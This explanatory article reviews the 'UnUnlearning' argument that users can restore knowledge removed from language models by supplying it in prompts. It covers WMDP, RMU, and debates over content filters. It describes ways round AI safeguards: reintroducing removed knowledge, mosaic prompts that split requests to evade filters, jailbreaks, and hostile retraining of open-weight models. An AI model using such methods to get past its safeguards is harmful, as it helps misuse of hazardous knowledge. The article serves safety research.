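# The "UnUnlearning" argument that unlearning alone cannot keep knowledge out of AI

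## What unlearning is and why it was turned on dangerous knowledge

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds certain data or knowledge. Researchers first developed it to protect people's privacy. More recently they have applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots, hoping to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. In *UnUnlearning*, a short paper dated 27 June 2024, Shumailov, Hayes and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that people can still use a model as if it knew what it has been made to forget. A user only has to supply or describe the missing knowledge in the prompt (the text that the model receives). They called this *ununlearning* and concluded that developers will need content filters as well as unlearning.

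### From deleting data to removing knowledge

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to demand that companies delete their personal data. Deleting a record from a database is routine, but a trained model does not store a record in any one place. Every training example slightly changes a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*, and nobody can afterwards pick out the ones that hold a particular person's medical history. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the early interest in unlearning to this problem. Machine learning researchers often take Article 17 to cover trained models as well as stored data, though that reading remains in dispute. If it holds, one person's request might oblige a company to scrap a model built from thousands of other people's data too.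 Unlearning promised a more proportionate response, which was to remove the influence of that person's data and keep the model.

The *forget set* is the data that someone wants removed from a model. The most direct way to remove it is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. The deleted data cannot have shaped the new model's weights, so researchers treat this retrained model as the standard to match. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The formal definition therefore compares probability distributions. *Exact unlearning* guarantees that its result follows the same distribution as A(D without F), where A is the training procedure, D is the full data and F is the forget set. An observer could not tell an unlearned model from a retrained one, even in principle. *Approximate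 unlearning*, which Shumailov and colleagues call inexact, alters the existing model and only tries to get close to a retrained one.

Developers settle for approximate unlearning because retraining a model is expensive. The leading general-purpose models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and a company might receive many thousands of deletion requests. It could retrain once for each batch of requests, but it would still have to pay for every round. Some exact methods organise training so that a deletion requires less retraining. Some approximate methods come with a mathematical proof that the altered model resembles a retrained one. Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all of those proofs concern older kinds of model, such as classifiers that label a picture as a cat or a dog, and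 do not carry over directly to models that generate text. The evidence that unlearning has worked in a language model therefore usually comes from testing the model afterwards.

Applying unlearning to dangerous knowledge changed what had to be deleted. Nobody can point to the knowledge of how to make a virus spread more easily the way a person can point to a record they want removed, because that knowledge is scattered across research papers and textbooks, and a model might work out parts of it from innocent material. Shumailov and colleagues therefore define a separate kind of unlearning "for content regulation", which targets information, whichever training documents it came from, to stop the model from producing forbidden content. Their argument concerns only this kind. They explicitly set privacy aside, and nothing in the paper counts against using unlearning to meet deletion requests.

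Bogen and colleagues describe the same shift as a slide from removal, which concerns what went into the weights, to suppression, which concerns what the model outputs. Removal does not guarantee suppression. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws something very like him, since these models generalise beyond their examples. Five of the nine people who wrote *UnUnlearning* also signed this paper, so its agreement with them is not independent support. A survey of the field, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), likewise ranks privacy as the most viable use of unlearning, because the data points to be removed are specific and identifiable, and treats removing harmful knowledge as a harder case.

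### WMDP and RMU

Until 2024, work on removing hazardous knowledge had no public benchmark. AI companies and governments tested models for such knowledge but kept the tests private. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released a public one that March in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP, which stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

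A public list of questions about how to build a weapon would itself help people build one. The test is therefore a "proxy", with questions that cover precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous material. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and a model that lacks knowledge of these components is of little use to someone trying to build the weapon. General biology and computing are not targets, and an unlearning method should preserve that knowledge.

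According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but a model that scores high is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Another limit, which matters throughout the dispute over ununlearning, is that the questions come without background material. A low score therefore doesn't show how much the model could help a user who supplies notes.

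Li and colleagues published an unlearning method alongside the test and called it CUT. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a later study that uses WMDP, gives the method's other name as RMU, which is now the usual name. The study lists 3,668 questions in the test, while Li and colleagues counted 4,157. RMU works on a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes on to the next layer.

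1. The developer gathers two collections of text, a forget set on hazardous subjects and a *retain set* of ordinary writing.
2. The developer chooses one layer of the model and draws a random direction, u, in the space of that layer's activations.
3. The model reads forget-set text, and training adjusts its weights so that the activations move towards u. Later layers now receive noise where they used to receive something they could work with.
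4. The model reads retain-set text, and training penalises it for drifting away from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.

Steps 3 and 4 happen together, as a single quantity that training tries to make small:

‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

Here h is the activations of the model being modified, h₀ is the activations of the frozen copy, f is forget-set text, and r is retain-set text. c sets how far to push the activations on f, and α sets how much weight to put on keeping the activations on r unchanged.

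This is approximate unlearning in a loose sense. The developer doesn't compare the result with a model retrained without the hazardous documents, and there is no proof that the two would be alike. Instead, the developer tests the model's accuracy on WMDP, which should fall, ideally to the 25% expected from blind guessing, and on a test of general knowledge such as MMLU, which should hold. Li and colleagues reported a large fall on WMDP and a mostly preserved score on MMLU.

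Researchers still work in this format. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the papers and documents that WMDP supplies for each subject as the forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. It includes RMU as a baseline. The newer method outperforms RMU on two small models, with lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores.

Li and colleagues wanted a safeguard that does not depend on the model refusing. Developers mostly rely on training models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past the refusal. Li and colleagues argued that an unlearned model would be safer even after a jailbreak because it would lack the harmful knowledge. They also acknowledged a drawback, since much of this knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, helps defenders as well as attackers. To address this, they suggested giving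 the public the unlearned model and keeping the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

### How the official assessment changed

After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government organised an international scientific assessment of AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim version, published in May 2024. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) stated that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", such as helping with explosives or with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It also warned that unlearning methods often fail to work robustly and can damage knowledge that developers want to keep.

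The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out the following January and gave the warning more prominence. It stated that current techniques "often suppress rather than fully remove such capabilities", so a model might appear to lack a harmful ability that someone could later reactivate. The same passage raised a doubt very close to the one in *UnUnlearning*. Even if developers used unlearning to remove a harmful skill, it was unclear whether the model could still do the harmful task by combining skills and knowledge that they wanted it to have.

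In the latest edition, from February 2026, Bengio and colleagues describe unlearning algorithms as "meant to actively suppress harmful capabilities". They still credit these methods with making models substantially safer, though they say the methods also impair some legitimate uses. In one place they still write of "removing" capabilities, but they add that doing this robustly has so far proved difficult. The emphasis has shifted modestly since 2024, but the experts never promised complete removal and have not given up on unlearning.

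Meanwhile, *training-data filtering*, which leaves unwanted documents out of the data before training begins, has gained more ground. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks careful selection of training data among the state-of-the-art ways to keep a model benign after other people modify it. It also reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Tamper resistance matters most for *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

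### Learning from the prompt, and filtering it

Unlearning and training-data filtering both affect what a model has in its weights, but a language model can also do a task or use a fact given only in the prompt. This ability is called *in-context learning*. Suppose a user writes that a "frendle" is a spoon kept only for stirring paint, and asks for a sentence with the word in it. The model might reply that the decorator rinsed her frendle before opening the blue tin, even though it never met the word in training. The reply does not change the model's weights, so it will not know the word in a new conversation without the definition.

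The example's one-line definition is enough only because the model already knows a good deal about spoons, paint and decorators. Shumailov and colleagues therefore define a model's knowledge as everything available to it, including the prompt and any documents it can look up, but unlearning affects only the part stored in the weights.

A *content filter* instead checks the queries that go into a model, or the responses that come out, while people are using it. The filter may be a separate program or part of the model itself. If a user asks for help with a nerve agent, the filter can block the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though filters take extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

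Training-data filtering sounds similar to content filtering but has different weaknesses. The developer does it once, across an enormous body of text in many languages. Sorting that much text is expensive, mistakes are inevitable, and the harm in a document may depend on who reads it and why. Training-data filtering also can't do anything about a document that a user later pastes into the prompt, which a content filter can inspect. However, the gaps it leaves in a model's knowledge remain wherever the weights are copied, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the company's separate content filter.

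## The argument that unlearning is not enough

Whatever a developer takes out of a model's weights, a user can put back through the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues build their whole argument, which concerns content regulation and not privacy, on that fact. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A model's knowledge is everything it can draw on when it answers: its weights, the prompt, and any documents that the system retrieves for it.
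2. Unlearning changes only the weights.
3. Exact unlearning yields a model equivalent to one that never saw the forget set. No method can remove data more thoroughly than that.
4. Such a model can still learn from its prompt.
5. A user who states or describes the missing knowledge in the prompt therefore gets a model that behaves as if it had never forgotten.
6. If this works against exact unlearning, it also works against approximate methods, which only try to match the exact result.
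7. A developer who wants to control what the model produces must therefore check what goes in and what comes out for as long as people use it.

The argument depends partly on the broad definition of knowledge in step 1. Under that definition, an unlearned model with a description of tigers in its prompt counts as having knowledge of tigers, so the developer has failed to keep that knowledge out. If "knowledge" meant only what the weights hold, the model would still lack it, even after a user supplied the description.

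Step 5 is the central claim, and it has a formal version:

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

M is the original model, and M̂ is the same model after unlearning. X̂ is a query that calls for the removed knowledge. "Prompt" is text the user adds, the plus sign joins it to the query, and ≈ means "approximately equal." The formula means that, with some added text, the unlearned model answers the query roughly as the original model does without it.

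The formula puts no limit on the added text. A user could paste in the complete answer and ask for it back, and any model that can copy text would satisfy the formula. The claim matters more if the user has to supply only a little.

### Why the argument starts from exact unlearning

Much of the criticism of unlearning is about flawed methods, so a defender can reply that a better method will work. Shumailov and colleagues instead assume a perfect method. Even if the developer finds and deletes every relevant document and pays for a full retraining, the user's one added sentence still brings the knowledge back, so waiting for better unlearning algorithms would not help.

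The argument depends mostly on this step, and the inference has a gap. Exact unlearning removes the influence of data as well as any method can, but another method might be better at stopping a model from *using* the knowledge. A model retrained without any mention of tigers will read a sentence about tigers as it reads any other sentence. RMU, by contrast, disrupts the processing of hazardous text, whether that text comes from the user's question or the user's notes. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* cites a finding that supports this distinction. Much of the effect of such methods comes from noise that enters when the model detects a harmful context, not from loss of the knowledge.

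So a crude method might resist ununlearning better than a perfect one, because it damages the model's ability to read about the subject at all. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this, finding that two small models treated with RMU could hardly use removed facts even when the prompt stated them. Step 6 therefore doesn't follow from step 5 by logic alone, and needs to be tested for each approximate method. Where step 6 fails, the same damage that provides the extra protection also makes the model worse at handling harmless text on the subject.

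### The animal example

The paper's worked example has six features and three animals. A cat is anything with an ear, an eye and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is also big and striped. A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops. (A dog would count as a cat on these terms, but the example only needs the structure.)

| Feature | Cat | Tiger | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | yes | yes, by being a cat | |
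| Eye | yes | yes, by being a cat | |
| Tail | yes | yes, by being a cat | |
| Big | | yes | yes |
| Striped | | yes | yes |
| Gallops | | | yes |

Suppose that knowledge of tigers is forbidden but knowledge of cats and zebras is allowed. The developer uses exact unlearning to remove the concept of a tiger. The new model still knows what a cat is, and it knows "big" and "striped" because it needs them for zebras. A user then types that a tiger is a big cat with stripes. The model knows every word in that sentence except "tiger", so it can recover all five features of a tiger. This would work whatever name the user gave the animal.

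The developer might try to stop this by removing a feature that the user's definition depends on, but every removal that blocks the definition also removes a permitted concept. Removing "striped" or "big" removes the concept of a zebra. Removing "ear", "eye" or "tail" breaks the definition by removing the concept of a cat, which it relies on. "Gallops" is the only feature the developer could remove without affecting Tiger, but removing it would lose the zebra and leave the definition working.

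Shumailov and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a weapons case, where the underlying knowledge is ordinary and has many legitimate uses. Bogen and colleagues argue that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high school curriculum, but that hardly anyone would want a model that knows no high school chemistry.

The example is so clear-cut because Tiger has no feature of its own. If its definition also included "roars", and neither cats nor zebras roared, the developer could remove "roars" without affecting the model's knowledge of the other two animals. The user would then have to explain roaring as well, which might be easy or hard. It is an empirical question how often dangerous knowledge includes a piece that no harmless knowledge needs and that a user can't easily explain, and an example with six features and three animals can't answer it.

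### Two kinds of ununlearning

The paper runs together two things that a user might do, and they make different demands on the user and on the model.

In *reintroduction*, the prompt contains the missing knowledge itself. The user, who must already have a protocol or manual, pastes it in and asks for help with it. The model only has to read and apply it, which current models do well with most subjects. This makes reintroduction the more plausible kind, but it also raises the question of how much harm the model adds when the user already has the document.

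In *reconstruction*, the prompt gives only a description, and the model derives the rest from what it still knows. The user needs to know roughly what to ask for, and the model must have kept the right pieces of knowledge and be able to combine them correctly. This assumes much more about the model, but it is also the more worrying case because the user can gain knowledge they didn't have before.

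The line about the big striped cat falls somewhere between the two. In the example it is pure reintroduction, because a tiger there has only five features and the user has supplied them all. Real tigers have more features than that. Given the same line, a model that had never read about tigers could guess from what it knows about cats that the animal hunts and eats meat, but it would have no grounds for saying that tigers live in Asia or swim well. The definition would restore only what the model could infer from it, and the original model knew much more.

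Shumailov and colleagues report no experiment on either kind, such as unlearning something from a model, putting it back through a prompt and comparing the answers. They argue from language models' general ability to use new information in a prompt, known as in-context learning, and their claim depends on that ability being strong. A model with weak in-context learning would resist ununlearning, but it would also be poor at summarising a report or following unfamiliar instructions. If the claim is right, ununlearning should get easier as models get better at using their prompts, and reconstruction should improve the most because it is harder for the model.

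### What the paper says would follow

Unlearning happens once, before release, but a user can bring the knowledge back in any later conversation. The paper's main conclusion is therefore that content filtering has to run continuously. If a user pastes in a weapons manual, a filter can look for that text in the input. When ununlearning works by reconstruction, though, the prompt may contain only permitted words, such as "big", "cat" and "stripes", so an input filter has little to detect and the forbidden material first appears in the answer.

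Filtering also requires information about the content to be blocked. Bogen and colleagues note that a company that removed every trace of Spiderman from its model would still need something in the wider system that recognises Spiderman. The problem is older than generative AI. Facebook once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves so that it could find and remove copies that others had posted without consent.

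Shumailov and colleagues also call for new definitions of unlearning. The standard definition compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, so a model can pass perfectly even if it relearns what a tiger is from a single sentence in its prompt. A definition suited to content regulation would have to cover what the model does with the prompts people might give it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* proposes a similar requirement, that removed knowledge should stay out of reach in long interactions, in new contexts and under deliberate attack.

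Some later work does define its goals by prompt and answer. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, count an answer as benign if it neither conveys the removed knowledge nor helps anyone infer or retrieve it. They then set out four situations:

- The model should answer a harmless question in an ordinary context.
- It should also answer a harmless question that comes with text from the forbidden subject.
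- It should not give up removed knowledge when someone asks for it directly.
- It should not give it up after a harmless opening either.

The four situations do not include the one that matters for ununlearning, in which a user asks for the removed knowledge and supplies part of it.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Suppose a developer has honestly removed a subject from a model, a user supplies the missing piece, and the model completes the harmful answer. The developer can say that the knowledge came from the user, and the user can say that the model did the reasoning. If the piece came from a document the system retrieved, a third party is involved. Shumailov and colleagues ask who should answer for the result. Bogen and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a user knows nearly everything and the model adds one missing detail, perhaps about a single chemical reaction,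 that is innocuous on its own. In both cases, the dangerous capability depends partly on information from outside the model.

The last idea is to teach the model that a topic is forbidden instead of keeping it ignorant of the topic. Shumailov and colleagues raise this idea themselves but doubt that it can be done. A model that must refuse to discuss tigers has to recognise a tiger from a description that never uses the word, which requires much of the knowledge the developer wanted to remove. It also has to avoid refusing to discuss other large cats and striped animals. According to the survey of open problems, a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might similarly fail to notice and avoid them in new settings. Removing a model's knowledge of a subject therefore conflicts with teaching it to avoid that subject.

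### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues have developed the argument most fully so far, in a paper from the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. The paper starts from the distinction between removal and suppression, then lists five "mismatches" between what people hope unlearning will do and what the methods do. Mismatches 2 and 3 are relevant to ununlearning.

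Mismatch 2 is that removal doesn't guarantee suppression. A developer might delete every document containing a particular phone number, and the model could still generate that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. It is also hard to choose what to delete. Deleting only the obvious documents leaves too much behind, but to be sure of removing Spiderman, the developer might have to delete comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. This is the same problem as in the tiger example, but with real training data.

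Bogen and colleagues treat CommonCanvas, a model that generates images from text, as a stand-in for a model that someone has retrained after deleting unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, so the data contains no such pictures. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it still produces a figure that resembles him. The data included people's own photographs, for instance from Disney World, and Mickey is in some of them.

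The Mickey example is a real model output, which the 2024 paper does not include. The example shows that a forget set can be too narrow, but it is not evidence that a prompt can restore something absent from the weights. The user supplied only a name, and the model could still produce Mickey because some material about him remained in the training data.

Mismatch 3 comes closer. It is the difference between a model and its outputs, which also depend on what the user types. In a hypothetical example, a company retrains its model without one person's data but keeps the data of many similar people. A user then enters facts about that person, such as an address and demographic details, and the model infers the person's state of health. In the terms used above, this is reconstruction, because the user provides public facts and the model provides the private one. Bogen and colleagues explicitly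 connect the example to ununlearning, and in their view even a wrong guess about someone's health can violate that person's privacy. The example extends ununlearning to privacy, which the 2024 paper had set aside.

### How others have used the paper

No conference or journal seems to have published the 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues. The computer science bibliography dblp listed it only as a preprint in October 2024, and Ling and colleagues still cited it as one in October 2026. People have cited it anyway, sometimes for claims it does not contain.

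*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* lists the UnUnlearning paper among works showing that suitable inputs can extract unlearned knowledge from language models. "Showing" is too strong, because the paper has no experiment. "Extract" is also an odd word for reintroduction, where the user already has the knowledge. The survey separately warns that a model might rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge, for example a security exploit from basic programming concepts. This is a stronger form of the point about reconstruction, because it doesn't require the user to describe the missing part. The survey presents it as a problem that evaluators need to check for, but doesn't measure how often it happens.

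Peng and colleagues describe ununlearning as something an adversary does to reverse unlearning, but they also try to make a version of it work better. They are concerned with protected but harmless material, such as a chapter of a copyrighted book or a user's own records. A company may have to erase such material from the weights, but a user who pastes in the chapter and asks about it should still get a good answer. They call this ability *contextual utility* and add a term to the training objective that rewards the model for keeping it. The formula M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂) therefore describes the desired result for a book chapter but a failure for a weapons manual. An unlearning method can't allow this for the chapter and prevent it for the manual unless it treats the two kinds of material differently.

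Legal scholars have also cited the paper. *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, examines what unlearning can do for privacy law. The article first cites the paper correctly, for the idea that prompts can bring forgotten information back. Later it credits the paper with showing that forensic attacks recover snippets of data when an unlearning method adds too little noise, and that an attacker with access to the weights can extract everything a filter hides. The paper contains neither finding. The article also cites it alongside the GDPR for general principles such as data minimisation and storage limits, which are not the paper's subject. The article's main recommendation, to treat unlearning as a partial remedy and combine it with other safeguards, doesn't depend on these citations, but a lawyer who relied on the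 article would wrongly think that the paper had tested attacks on real models.

Whether ununlearning matters for privacy law depends on what the law protects. Bogen and colleagues suggest that deleting the data may be enough if the complaint is about training on someone's data without consent, even if the model can still infer things about that person from other data the company processed with proper consent. But California's privacy regulators treat inferred facts as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone. A health condition a model inferred from a prompt could fall under that rule even if the deletion was flawless.

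## The case for removing knowledge all the same

Someone can accept the argument about ununlearning and still want dangerous knowledge out of a model, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) do in *Deep Ignorance*. They left text about biological threats out of the training data and found that the resulting models could still use such text when it was in a prompt, but they recommend this filtering as one safeguard among several. They agree with Shumailov and colleagues that ununlearning happens, but disagree about how much it matters.

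### How much harm the model adds

A user who pastes a dangerous protocol into a prompt already has the protocol. The relevant measure is therefore *uplift*, the difference between what a person can do with the model and what the same person could do without it. O'Brien and colleagues write in a footnote that if a model's search tool can find harmful material, the model probably offers limited uplift, because people can run the search themselves. Removal would stop the model from being a source of dangerous knowledge and would leave only material the user could get anyway.

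The footnote gives no measurement and treats finding a document as the hard part. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who has obtained a recipe for a toxic molecule but cannot follow parts of it. A model could explain those parts in detail or fill in the one missing step. Either way, the user supplies most of the knowledge, but the model's help may still determine whether the attempt succeeds. Company safety frameworks already take the user into account. OpenAI's, as Bogen and colleagues quote it, sets its "high" threshold partly by whether a model gives meaningfully better help to someone with only basic training in a relevant field. But Bogen and colleagues expressly set aside whether a search engine would have served the user just as well, so they leave the footnote's claim unanswered.

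Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, the novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. This is evidence against the idea that anyone who can search the internet gains little from a model.

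However, these were ordinary models whose knowledge of biology had not been removed. The gain could have come from what the models knew, or from their skill at explaining things the novices could have looked up. The models often did better alone than the novices who used them, which suggests that the models' own knowledge and reasoning accounted for much of the gain. If it was mostly knowledge, removing that knowledge would have eliminated a good part of the gain. A test of the footnote's claim would give one group a search tool and a model without the knowledge, and another group the search tool alone. The tasks also took place on a computer, so they didn't show whether the novices could grow a virus.

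The added-harm objection applies only to reintroduction, since a user who succeeds at reconstruction does learn something new.

### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check every prompt and answer. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer do this, and it can't recall the copies. As Bogen and colleagues point out, an open-weight model has no system around it, so whoever builds a product on it has to add the filters, and someone with bad intentions won't. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. A large and capable class of models therefore lacks the filtering that Shumailov and colleagues recommend. By contrast, if a company removes knowledge from the weights before publishing them, every copy lacks it too.

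Shumailov and colleagues rightly extend their warning to openly released models. If nobody filters the prompts, a user can paste in whatever the developer removed. The user can also retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, far more than earlier safeguards, but they themselves ask whether that is enough. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost.

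They suspect that the real obstacle is finding good text to train on. Based on the cost of making WMDP, they guess that a suitable collection might take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble than WMDP's proxies. They add that nobody has a good understanding of how the effort put into such a collection relates to the damage it can do. Even if their guess is right, the obstacle only affects someone who wants to teach the model a whole subject. Someone with one good protocol can put it in a prompt without collecting text or retraining the model.

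Unlearning is insufficient for an open-weight model, but this gives a developer little to act on, because the developer cannot enforce the measure that is supposed to compensate. The developer can either remove the knowledge and publish the weights, accepting that some people will restore it, or keep the weights private.

Removal may help a closed model too. O'Brien and colleagues expect that some attacks will always get past input classifiers, and an attacker who gets past one gains less from a model that doesn't know the subject. They also mention *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer who can show that a model still lacks the knowledge after many kinds of tampering has good evidence that it lacks the ability, which is a stronger claim than that it usually refuses.

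### Knowledge for some users and not others

Shumailov and colleagues treat a model's ability to use a document in its prompt as a loophole, but it is also one of the main reasons people find models useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use this ability to control access to dual-use knowledge (knowledge that can be used for harm or good). The company would leave the knowledge out of the model, keep it in a separate database, and let the model consult the database only when working for a trusted user, such as a vaccine researcher. Unlike the two-model scheme that Li and colleagues proposed, this needs only one model, and the company can correct or withdraw a document without retraining anything.

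Trusted access requires a model that can still understand text about the subject. Leaving documents out of training preserves that ability. RMU scrambles how the model processes such text, so it would probably keep the model from helping even a vaccine researcher. The same damage makes the model resist ununlearning, so a developer has to choose between that resistance and trusted access.

The database also doesn't stop untrusted users from finding documents themselves and pasting them in, and the model would read those just as well. The company would have to check who its users are and inspect what untrusted users paste in. A trusted-access system therefore needs content filters at least as much as ordinary access does.

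The harmless material that Peng and colleagues have in mind is less contentious. Someone who pastes in their own records wants help with them, and making the model unable to read them protects nobody. Shumailov and colleagues could agree, since they argue only about forbidden content.

### What a content filter cannot recognise

Shumailov and colleagues concede that content filtering is probably limited as well, for reasons given in an earlier paper that Shumailov co-wrote. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) argues that nobody can always tell from a single exchange whether it is harmful.

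Part of Glukhov and colleagues' case concerns computer code. Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a forbidden way. A filter meant to block all malware would need such a procedure. They admit that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they cite the long-standing difficulty of detecting malware with antivirus software as a sign that the practical problem is hard too.

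Glukhov and colleagues' next argument covers any kind of text. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer by a reversible rule the user has chosen. A forbidden text remains forbidden after rewriting, because the user can turn it back. But for any innocent-looking text, some rule would produce it from a forbidden one. A filter that sees only the output and doesn't know the rule can't clear any text with certainty, so it has to permit everything or nothing. They say the proof doesn't cover a filter that considers the prompt and the answer together.

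A user could also get past such a filter with what Glukhov and colleagues call *mosaic prompts*, by asking for several harmless parts in separate conversations and then putting them together. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that are each unremarkable, and a filter that checks only one conversation can't detect what a function is for. The user does have to know how the parts fit. In the extreme case, a model that can output the alphabet has "supplied" every forbidden text, but only to someone who could already spell it out. This is the added-harm objection, now used to defend filters, and Glukhov and colleagues accept it. They conclude that people should assess the risk case by case and borrow methods from computer security, such as user monitoring and access controls that separate trusted from untrusted users. The version published at the ICML machine learning conference, *Position*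 (2024), keeps both themes, the difficulty of verifying what an output means and of spotting threats made from parts.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues later proved, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that anyone can make quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. A harmful request can be hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to open and the filter doesn't. They acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, so the theorem doesn't show that filters must fail on any particular commercial model, only that no much faster external filter can work for every model.

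The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), draws the practical lesson that a developer can't police a model from outside with far fewer resources than the model uses. Yet developers usually make their filters much smaller than their models, because a large filter is slow and expensive. A second theorem covers filters on the output and holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model. It applies where the harm is hard to judge from the text, as with a business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain customers. Instructions for a weapon are usually easier to recognise, so this theorem probably matters less here.

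Filters also have more ordinary limitations. Bogen and colleagues pointed out that a filter must recognise what it blocks. This seems tolerable, since users can't question a filter the way they question a model. But Shumailov and colleagues observe that when a model rejects a request for a particular chemical recipe, a malicious user may learn which recipes are worth pursuing. A model that lacks the knowledge doesn't give users this hint.

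Determined users can get around unlearning, but they can get around filters too, and rejecting every safeguard with this weakness would leave none. This makes it harder to dismiss unlearning for that reason, though it doesn't show that unlearning works. Safeguards are better compared by how much each one reduces harm and what drawbacks it has.

### How filters perform in use

Some of the best public data on classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs come from two Anthropic papers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, which is about 19 more refusals. They added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests, they held up against varied jailbreaks, including kinds they had not been trained on.

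*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage design that uses less computation. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's own activations, checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger, separate classifier. This adds 3.5% more computation, compared with 150% for a single classifier that examines every exchange in full. Both percentages use Anthropic's previous system as their baseline, so neither is directly comparable with the 23.7%. Testers found serious vulnerabilities at a little over half the rate they did with the single classifier, but refusals rose slightly, from 0.038% to 0.05% of real queries.

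These results weaken the complaint that filters are too expensive or too intrusive. They also show a way around some of the theory, because probes read a model's internal states, and neither Ball and colleagues nor Glukhov and colleagues consider methods that do this.

The refusal rates include correct refusals as well as false alarms, so the share of harmless queries blocked by mistake could be even lower. But these rates measure the burden on ordinary users, not how well the system stops misuse, and a filter that blocked nothing would have a refusal rate of zero. Safeguards did less well against people seeking sensitive information in Zhang's study, where 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite the safeguards. That figure covers several models and is self-reported, and much dual-use information is material that a developer may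 not have wanted to block. Even so, good results for one company's classifiers do not show that other companies' safeguards work as well.

### One layer among several

The best reason to combine removal with content filters is that they have different weak points. A disguised question may get past a filter, but it then reaches a model that lacks the knowledge to answer it. The user has to supply that knowledge in the prompt, where a filter may detect it. If the model reconstructs the removed knowledge, the developer still depends on a filter that checks its answers.

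*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* takes a similar middle position, accepting unlearning for dangerous capabilities as one component of a broader safety framework but not as a complete solution. The survey considers unlearning most viable for privacy. It also warns that safeguards can interfere with each other and that combining several may compound the loss of performance. Unlearning might push a model towards a different, less familiar route to the same harmful substance. Each added safeguard therefore needs to be tested together with the others.

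They recommend that researchers look for specific cases where removing data works and develop other ways to control capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues, three of whom (Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal) also worked on the survey, are more hopeful about removing precise scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training text. They suspect that leaving documents out of training works well for such knowledge, but they don't expect it to work for tendencies such as rudeness or going along with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge. On that view, how much removal can achieve depends on whether the danger comes from a few hard-to-find facts or from skill at combining common ones.

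## What happens when removed knowledge is put back in the prompt

Experiments largely support the suspicion that a crude unlearning method can resist ununlearning better than a perfect one. Most of the evidence concerns reintroduction rather than reconstruction.

### Models that never saw the documents

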